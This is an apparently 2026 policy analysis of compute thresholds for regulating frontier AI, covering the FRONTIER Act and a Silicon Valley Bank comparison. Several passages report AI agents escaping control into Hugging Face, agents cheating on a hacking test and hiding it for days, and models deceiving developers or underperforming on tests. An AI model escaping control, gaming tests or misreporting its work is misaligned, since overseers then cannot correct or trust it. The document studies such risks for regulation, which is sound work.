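Kumar and Manning's 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. The May 2026 count was more than 30 above 10^25, an increase of about seven a year. At that pace there would be about 50 by the end of 2028, about half the low end of the forecast.

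That count is almost certainly too low. Developers have become less willing to publish their compute, so a public list includes only the models whose compute someone could estimate. The figure of "more than 30" was already circulating by mid-2025, which suggests that the May 2026 page repeated an old number. The forecast may still prove too high, but these counts are not good enough to show that.

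There is no good public count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this estimate relies on the growth rate. Compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, or tenfold every 17 to 20 months. About 20 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, so at that pace they would have had about 20 successors above 10^26 by the summer of 2026. This assumes that every developer kept up with the leaders, which some surely didn't.

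Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a roughly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The leading models use about 10^27 operations, so this threshold would now be about 10^26, the same as the American states' fixed thresholds, but it would rise with the next generation of models.

### The argument over what a threshold is for

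In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, spring 2024), Ball argues that moving a compute threshold over time doesn't make it work. Banking law can sort banks by their capital because banks want to grow. Compute is a cost, so AI developers want to use less of it for the same result, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to. If governments raise the threshold to keep up with the leading developers, smaller companies soon have the same abilities with no oversight. If governments leave it where it is, it ends up covering much of the industry.

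The events of July 2026 make it hard to maintain another of Ball's arguments, that a rule covering only the largest companies adds little because they already take safety seriously. OpenAI was testing its models for the ability to escape control, and Hugging Face still had to stop the agents itself.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm when the primer came out, disputes the link between compute and ability. The primer, which draws on Hooker's longer essay, notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training operations is smaller, at about five times. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama was also newer. Hooker's evidence shows that a small model can beat an older large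 one, but not that small models beat large ones of the same date from equally skilled developers, which is the comparison that matters for a filter meant to catch new abilities.

Heim and Koessler and Pistillo accept most of these facts, but they would use training compute only as a first filter. Transformer argues that without such a filter, governments would have to require expensive tests of thousands of harmless models, which the startups that critics want to protect couldn't afford. If tests at one level of compute find nothing dangerous, regulators can raise the threshold and exempt developers below it.

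The dispute with Ball is over whether the first appearance of an ability is what matters. For a hacking tool, the spread matters too, because harm grows as more people get the tool, and a threshold that tracks the leading developers misses this. For loss of control, the first appearance matters more. The first system able to evade its developers will face people who have never dealt with one, probably inside a company that has crossed every existing threshold. Later, smaller copies will also be dangerous, but by then some people will know what to look for.

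In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 and asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Testing for the ability instead

The federal government has tried the approach that Newsom seemed to prefer. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute figure. It gave several agencies until 1 August to develop a classified set of tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model".

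Developers can ask whether a model qualifies while they are still building it. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The original draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. Under the order's terms, the whole arrangement is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, so developers may not rely much on the arrangement being voluntary.

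The order applies a capability trigger to models and addresses criminal misuse separately, by directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The test has advantages over a compute count. It applies however a developer reached the ability, including through reinforcement learning, clever algorithms or model expansion, and it would cover a small model that is very good at hacking. Washington had just seen why this might matter when Anthropic said in April that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws.

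Its gaps are serious for loss of control, however:

- It covers hacking only. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order doesn't address AI governance outside cybersecurity. A model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at deceiving its developers or automating AI research would pass unnoticed.
- The access period ends with a release. OpenAI's prototype was never going to have one, so OpenAI would have had to come forward for no reason but caution.
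- A test needs a finished model, or something close to it. The dangerous period may already have begun.
- The score has to be honest. OpenAI's agents cheated on a hacking test in July and spent days hiding it. A model could equally do badly on purpose, or its developer could train it to.
- Failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. A better prompt, more tools or more time to think may bring it out later.

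Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to beat the test. But outsiders can't check the agency's decisions, and a developer planning a model can't know whether the order will cover it, whereas the European threshold is a published number.

Legislators could combine compute and performance triggers. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much in 2024. The legislature dropped the second part before the bill reached Newsom. That part would have tied the threshold to ability and covered far more companies each year.

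### Counting the company's money

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that laws should not set thresholds by either compute or training cost. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and would like the law to exempt them. Their technical objection is still fair, because several companies can now contribute to one model. DeepSeek made one of its 70-billion-parameter models by training Meta's Llama further on reasoning examples from its own larger model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that this last step cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it at the two companies cost closer to $1 billion. It is hard to say which figure a law should use.

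Revenue avoids the problem because accountants already calculate it, and it also shows which companies can afford lawyers. But it is a weak test for loss of control, because a model can be dangerous without having customers. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars in its first year without selling anything.

Appenzeller and Perault reject a $5 million cut-off proposed in Colorado because it would catch many startups. The much higher figures they prefer would exempt nearly every company. One is $550 billion, from a bill on competition in online markets. That bill also let a company's stock-market value count towards the figure, and Google would have been exempt if only revenue had counted. Another is $100 billion, from a Texas proposal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was near that figure when Appenzeller and Perault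 wrote.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose, and their own evidence supports this. They estimate that as much as 90 per cent of a model's true cost goes on data, experiments and failed attempts before the final training run. If so, a company's total spending on AI research is a better guide to how advanced its work is than the compute used for any one model. A duty on companies above some level of spending would cover unreleased models and internal agents, and a developer couldn't escape it by splitting runs or expanding old models. Epoch AI lists organisation-level regulation among its options for similar reasons.

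Transformer objects that spending on a model tracks its performance even less well than compute does, and a company-wide total would be less precise still, because it doesn't identify which model to examine. It could also miss a lab that has good ideas but spends little. A spending test would work best for duties that apply to a company as a whole, such as securing its systems, monitoring its own agents and reporting when they misbehave.

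### A lower line for biology

The third alternative still uses a compute threshold but lowers it for one type of model. The 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. That much compute would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices and take 100 A100s a little over five weeks.

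Specialised models can be dangerous even when they are very small by chatbot standards. Researchers modified MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. A model like that would fall far below any general compute threshold. Even a threshold of 10^23 operations might be too high, and Pistillo and his co-authors warn that in some fields models may need so little compute that no threshold is practical.

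The word "primarily" also causes problems. Suppose a company trains a general model with 5 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of them on biological sequences. That is 5 × 10^23 operations on biology, five times the special threshold, but the rule doesn't apply because most of the data was not biological. An inspector would also need to see the training data to check the proportion, which is much more intrusive than asking for a chip count.

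A separate compute threshold for models trained on a particular kind of data suits misuse, because legislators can name the subject that worries them. The threshold for biological models does nothing about loss of control, since a protein model doesn't make plans or hide from its operators, and no obvious kind of training data distinguishes a model likely to escape. The closest equivalent might be a separate threshold for reinforcement learning on long autonomous tasks, because developers train the relevant skills there. Nobody has much evidence yet on where to set it.

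| Case | 10^26 compute trigger | June 2026 hacking test | $500 million revenue test | 10^23 biological line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased prototype | Very likely | Only if OpenAI came forward | Yes, through the company | No |
| A rich laboratory with no sales that trains a model past 10^26 | Yes | Only if it came forward and the model hacked well | No | No |
| A protein-design model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations | No | No | Depends on the company | Yes |
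| A small startup's agent, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, that hides its actions | No | Only if it came forward and the agent hacked well | No | No |

None of the four rules reliably covers the startup's agent. Lowering the general threshold to 10^24 would cover it, but would also add many ordinary models to the list. It is uncertain whether such an agent can be dangerous yet. The algorithms that might make it dangerous are improving, and the evidence that they benefit the largest training runs most comes from small experiments and invented examples.

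## The FRONTIER Act, whose compute threshold regulators may raise but not lower

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so a law that uses one must also specify who may change it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that would set one national framework for frontier models, would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold but let no official lower it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier, and one co-sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited it in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had already put the same threshold in a discussion draft in early June, so the intrusion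 can't explain that figure.

### Which models and which risks

The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, produce general-purpose output and be adaptable to many tasks, so a protein-design tool wouldn't qualify however much compute was used to train it.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, its model crosses the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The rule is harder to apply when two companies are involved. If a startup downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^20, the text can be read as counting either the model's whole history or only the startup's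 own computing. Under the first reading, the startup has made a frontier model and may owe a transparency report, which it would not owe under the second. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

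1. giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evading the control of its developer or user

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", some of which count even if they cause no harm. Those include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute.

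The bill doesn't define loss of control. The Canary Institute reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, which would have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. The bill's exception for evaluations wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because it applies only to deception.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a crime committed with a frontier model is reportable only if it causes catastrophic harm, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations.

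### The size tests

Every frontier developer has the basic duties, whatever its size. Two size tests determine which developers have further duties. Each test covers the previous 36 months, includes affiliates, and requires the developer to meet thresholds for both revenue and AI spending.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report for each new or substantially changed model; incident reports |
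| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, that means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute estimates that the top tier includes roughly five companies.

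The June draft exempted any company with $50 million or less in revenue the year before, so a rich laboratory with no sales could have trained a model of any size without having any duties under the bill. The July text would apply the basic duties to such a laboratory, but not those of the higher tiers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but wants to close this gap by letting either revenue or spending place a company in the top tier. The change seems worth making, because a laboratory that only does research could easily be the first to lose control of a model.

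California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same 10^26 compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act and much the same definition of catastrophe. Their triggers differ from the federal bill's mainly in the size test, which is $500 million in annual revenue with no spending condition. A company that earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI in each of three years would be large under the federal bill but far below the states' revenue threshold. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that spent $200 million a year on AI would be large in California but not under the federal bill. Neither approach covers a model below 10^26.

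### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers developers in every tier and, unlike the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act, doesn't require a prior incident.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, if necessary without warning the company. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the order would lapse a week after the decision or at the end of its term, whichever came first. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

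An order can also cover models below the compute threshold. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it applies to any fine-tuned, shrunken or merged version of the named model. It also applies to any model developed after the order that relies in substantial part on the named model's outputs for training. If a company distilled a banned frontier model into a 30-billion-parameter one, the order would cover the small model even though its training took only 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

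An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights before the order and fine-tunes them alone probably isn't bound. The power to issue orders doesn't cover small models built without using a frontier model.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit protects only frontier models, so the government could still use other powers, such as export controls, against a smaller model.

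### A threshold that moves one way

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may increase the compute threshold and the dollar figures by regulation. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect at least 180 days after the final regulation.

The bill's criteria for setting the threshold can favor lowering it, which the Under Secretary has no power to do. The Under Secretary must pick the level "best calculated" to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so they are often a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that 3 × 10^25 was the right figure would have to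 leave the threshold at 10^26. The bill doesn't require the published review to consider a decrease.

The clause has a sensible purpose. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. A startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would know that no regulation could bring it under the law. Letting regulators raise the threshold also addresses David Sacks's complaint about the draft bill attributed to Anthropic, that a fixed threshold eventually covers most of Silicon Valley.

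The ban on lowering the threshold would also prevent one bad response to a misuse scandal. After a wave of deepfake fraud, an official who wanted to look tough might cut the threshold to 10^23 operations. Staff would then spend time on paperwork about translation software instead of watching for models that evade their developers' control.

The FRONTIER Act protects much less against raising the threshold too far than against lowering it. The leading models use about 10^27 operations, so an increase to 10^28 would exempt all of them. That would violate the instruction to cover dangerous models, and somebody might be able to challenge it in court. But regulators can raise the threshold with only a regulation, while lowering it takes an Act of Congress.

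If attackers killed 60 people with a nerve agent, using expert help from an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover similar models or add a test of what a model can do. The Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order either, unless the model was derived from a frontier model already subject to an order. Any change to the trigger would have to come from Congress, which could also rewrite it entirely. An official with the power to lower the threshold as well as raise it could make a smaller change.

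King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, and would prefer to add a capability trigger that covers models with high scores on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. The Canary Institute would let the Under Secretary lower the threshold but not raise it. This would address the erosion problem better, but the list of covered models would grow every year as more developers crossed 10^26.

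A threshold that regulators can both raise and lower looks best. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update. In comments on a draft report for California, LawAI expected compute thresholds to cover too much, too little or both. The FRONTIER Act lets regulators correct only a threshold that covers too much, because they may raise it but not lower it.

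### When Congress must approve the change

By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would require developers of systems above 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the act covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

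| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | Either |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Either |
| California SB 53 | State legislature, after an official review | Either |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either |

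After a disaster with a small model, both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave the decision to Congress. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, however, the Energy Secretary could give Congress a proposed definition, which would not have to depend on compute. A technical proposal from the department that runs the tests would probably be better than one that legislators wrote hurriedly in the weeks after an attack.

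The threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would change more slowly when nothing has gone wrong. Congress rarely finds time for technical updates, so the threshold might stay at 10^26 for years after everyone agreed it should move. But regulators couldn't raise it, which better protects the bill against an official who wants to exempt the industry. Supporters of a rule aimed at loss of control might reasonably prefer that.

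### What happened to the fraud penalties

The 269-page June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, covered much more than frontier models. Its first title contained the rules for frontier developers and, a few pages later, higher penalties called "AI Fraud Deterrence".

These were essentially the penalties in the AI Fraud Deterrence Act of 2025, and like that bill they applied whatever model the criminal used.

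The bill's frontier rules and fraud penalties had different triggers and different definitions of artificial intelligence. The frontier rules used a definition written for the bill, while the fraud penalties used one from a 2020 statute. Obernolte and Trahan could punish fraud without changing the 10^26 threshold, because it did not limit the fraud penalties.

The FRONTIER Act includes none of the draft's fraud provisions, which remain in the separate fraud bill. The sponsors also dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, so there is little reason to think they had turned against the fraud penalties in particular. King describes the July bill as a narrower version that followed heavy criticism of the draft. The Canary Institute guesses that the other sections were included to win votes.

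Congress can therefore easily combine the two kinds of rule or separate them. After a fraud scandal, a package might help the frontier rules pass, because members who wanted to vote against fraud would have to vote for both. But a package also attracts more opponents. The June draft drew objections from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Congress could respond to a wave of fraud by passing only the fraud rules, which would do nothing about loss of control.

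### What states could still do about misuse

The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, King reports. The July bill would override state laws on only three subjects, with no expiry date: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

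The sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the preemption clause's targets. The text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers laws already in force. If the sponsors are right, the federal threshold would replace all three state thresholds. California's Department of Technology could still recommend a lower figure, but the legislature would have little power to act on it.

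At least one leading developer supports this bargain. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a developer's blueprint from June that would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

Most state law on misuse would stay in place. States could still:

- enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as those on fraud and murder
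- regulate people and companies that use or deploy AI, through criminal, consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and contract law
- protect minors from harm by AI systems, including sexually explicit content
- set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI

State prosecutors could still charge people who publish sexual deepfakes and seize the websites that host them. Even Minnesota's ban on nudification tools should survive preemption, because it isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

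State reporting rules are a harder case. After Tumbler Ridge, a state might want to require chatbot companies to tell the police when a user appears to be planning a shooting. The preemption clause covers rules that make a developer report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" to a government body. It isn't limited to frontier models, and it lists catastrophic harm only as one example. A company like OpenAI could argue that the state was regulating it as a developer, and the state would answer that it was regulating a deployed service. A law limited to protecting minors would be easier to defend.

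The same clause applies to anyone who builds or trains an AI model of any size. After a disaster with a small model, a state might therefore be unable to make developers of such models report incidents, and the federal law wouldn't require it either. States would have a better argument for imposing disclosure and audit rules on small models, because those parts of the clause depend on "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines only for frontier models.

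### A $2 billion fraud wave

Suppose criminals use the 30-billion-parameter open model from the earlier examples to write messages and run conversations for payment fraud. The model was trained with 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Over one year, victims lose $2 billion in total, twice the damage figure in the bill.

The model is probably a foundation model, since it is general-purpose and trained on broad data. It is not a frontier model, because that definition requires more than 10^26 operations and this model used about 1/37 of that. Even if the criminals fine-tuned it on one A100 for a year, they would add less than 10^22 operations.

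Nothing else in the bill applies either. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident both require a frontier model, so the $2 billion is irrelevant, the developer owes no report, and the Secretary can't issue an emergency order. This would be true even if the developer were Google, which publishes small open models and also trains some of the largest ones. Google would have duties for its frontier models, but the fraud didn't involve one.

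Suppose instead that the gang used a flagship model above the threshold. The fraud would still face two obstacles:

- **A single incident.** The FBI's AI-linked complaints for 2025 averaged about $40,000 each. At that rate the wave is about 50,000 separate thefts, none of them remotely near $1 billion. The bill doesn't define "single incident", and a government lawyer might argue that one coordinated campaign counts as one. The June draft didn't have this condition, so the July bill made it harder to treat a wave of small frauds as a catastrophe.
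- **No meaningful human oversight.** The bill counts theft by false pretences, which is what fraud is, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight or intervention. A gang that chooses the targets and collects the money is supervising the model, if not in a way anyone would want.

In a third version, which comes closer, agents running on a flagship model could find the victims, hold the conversations and move the money with nobody paying attention.

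| Condition | Small open model | Flagship model directed by a gang | Flagship agents acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than $1 billion in a single incident | Doesn't arise | Probably not | Arguable |
| Theft without meaningful human oversight | Doesn't arise | No | Yes |

If the threshold were lowered to 10^24, the small model would meet the first condition, but the other two would still exclude a fraud that people directed. The power to lower the threshold would therefore give the Under Secretary little help against this kind of crime. Ordinary fraud law would apply to the criminals whatever the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that law.

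### Criticism and status

The strongest critics of the June draft were happier with the FRONTIER Act in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the Act was meaningfully better than the draft.

Others on the safety side still see serious faults in the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that preemption would begin at once, while the system of licensed verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support part of this. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed a verifier the day they were finished, a very large developer would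 still have another year to hire one. ARI also objects that developers would decide whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it.

ARI and the Canary Institute both regret the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections. The Canary Institute also warns that the bill lacks a severability clause, which would specify what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. It argues that a court could strike down the federal transparency duties but leave the preemption of state laws in force.

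*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary, whose office would implement it, in one line of the definitions and authorises no money. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. An office without staff would struggle to review the threshold properly, whether to raise it or lower it.

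Most objections from the other side concern the June draft, which industry groups opposed. The sponsors have since limited the costliest duties to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. King, who favours light regulation, approves of this change and of having a single national rule instead of different reporting duties in each state.

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in September. There is no sign that either committee or the full House has voted on it since. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If the sponsors reintroduce it, they could change a few words to let regulators lower the threshold as well as raise it.

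## Two earlier disasters that began below a regulatory threshold

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a compute threshold after a disaster involving a model below it. American officials have made similar decisions about banks and dangerous chemicals. In 2023 a bank collapsed after Congress had raised the size at which the strictest rules applied. In 2013 a fertiliser store in Texas blew up because of a chemical missing from a federal safety list. Investigators found gaps in the rules in both cases, but by late 2026 the bank threshold had not come down and the chemical was still not on the list.

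### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set tougher standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards cover the capital a bank needs to absorb losses, the cash and easily sold assets it must hold, stress tests (simulations of a crisis) and plans for winding up the group if it fails. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards to groups with at least $100 billion. It freed groups below $100 billion from most of the standards.

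The Fed made little use of that discretion. In 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lowest, Category IV, fewer requirements and long transition periods. It had already raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank served mostly technology and life-science companies. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's review. That put the group below the main threshold but within the range where the Fed had discretion. The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, together about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits.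 California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

Fed staff compared the rules the group faced with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the changes that followed:

| | Under the earlier rules | In March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2020 | Due in 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the company | Twice a year | None required |
| Internal tests of access to cash | Monthly | Quarterly |
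| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full requirement | Not yet in force |
| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Reduced the group's capital | Group could leave them out |
| Plan for winding up the parent group | Required | Not required |

The liquidity coverage ratio shows best what the changes cost:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ expected net outflows in a 30-day crisis

Under the full requirement, the ratio must be at least 100 per cent. Federal Reserve staff calculated that the group would have missed this at the end of every month from March 2022, a year before the failure, to February 2023, with a low of 73 per cent in September 2022. Under a reduced version, which would have applied to the group from late 2023, it would have passed throughout, with a ratio of about 102 or 103 per cent.

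The old, stricter rules wouldn't have stopped the run by themselves. In February 2023 they would have required the group to hold about $14 billion more in easily sold assets, a tenth of the roughly $140 billion that customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw. Counting the paper losses would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the required 7 per cent. The main argument for the old rules is that they would have forced managers and supervisors to act sooner.

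The group would also have come under the strictest of the old rules. Before 2019, the full liquidity requirement and the rule on paper losses applied to any group with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. This group passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020 and never reached $250 billion in assets. The foreign exposure test would have covered a bank that the size threshold missed, much as the European Commission can designate an AI model that falls below 10^25 operations. But the Fed's staff pointed out that the bank might have limited its foreign business to stay outside the rules.

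### Who was to blame?

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, on 28 April. The review reached four conclusions. First, the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. Second, supervisors hadn't understood how vulnerable the bank was. Third, when supervisors did find problems, they were slow to make the bank fix them. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fourth, lighter rules and a less assertive approach to supervision had made the Fed's oversight worse.

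By raising the threshold for intensive supervision to $100 billion, the Fed delayed closer attention to the group by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020 while the group grew quickly. Once it crossed the threshold, the team supervising it grew from about eight people to 20.

Others blamed the rules less. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported an argument that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, was more likely than the enhanced standards to have caught the bank's problems. The argument has some force, because the Fed's stress tests in those years mostly simulated a recession with falling interest rates, whereas rising rates hurt this bank.

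The Fed's inspector general was harsher about supervisory staff than Barr was. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general blamed the lighter rules for weaker supervision only while the group had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That period matters a lot, because the Fed had removed exactly that asset range from intensive supervision. Barr wasn't a neutral judge, since he was assessing his predecessor's policy and a failure during his own tenure.

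### What became of the proposals

Within days of the failure, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter, both Democrats, introduced a bill to return the threshold to $50 billion by repealing the part of the 2018 law that had raised it. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* also listed changing the $250 billion and $100 billion figures as an option for Congress. Congress did not pass the bill or any other change to the threshold.

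The Biden administration asked regulators to use their existing powers. KPMG's *Bank Regulatory Change* (2023) reports that the administration wanted them to restore the earlier rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. This would have removed most of the main threshold's effect without changing the threshold itself. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reports that Barr promised to revisit the rules for banks above $100 billion. The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, supported Barr's recommendations.

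In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital standards for banks above $100 billion. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the lighter rules in 2019, warned that such reforms could threaten financial stability, according to Banking Exchange. Regulators never finalized the proposal. By March 2026 Bowman had Barr's old job, and the agencies were formally rescinding the proposal, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026).

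Their replacement plan would lower capital requirements overall. The Fed's board approved it six to one, with Barr dissenting, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The plan did include one change based on the failure, which would require banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets to count most of their paper gains and losses in their capital, phased in over five years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the Fed was preparing to finalise the capital rules for the largest banks, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported. The change for mid-sized banks is in a separate proposal, and it isn't clear when the Fed will finish it.

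The threshold is still where Congress set it in 2018. In March a Fed notice in the Federal Register (2026) gave the same $250 billion, with discretion for banks from $100 billion. Regulators may soon add a stricter rule for banks above the lower figure, but they are also preparing to raise both figures. In January the Fed's Bowman suggested adjusting its thresholds for economic growth. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, a Risk.net analysis, put the increase at 41.8 per cent, which would raise $100 billion to about $142 billion and $250 billion to about $355 billion. In October *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Fed planned to revise its thresholds so that tougher standards start at a larger size.

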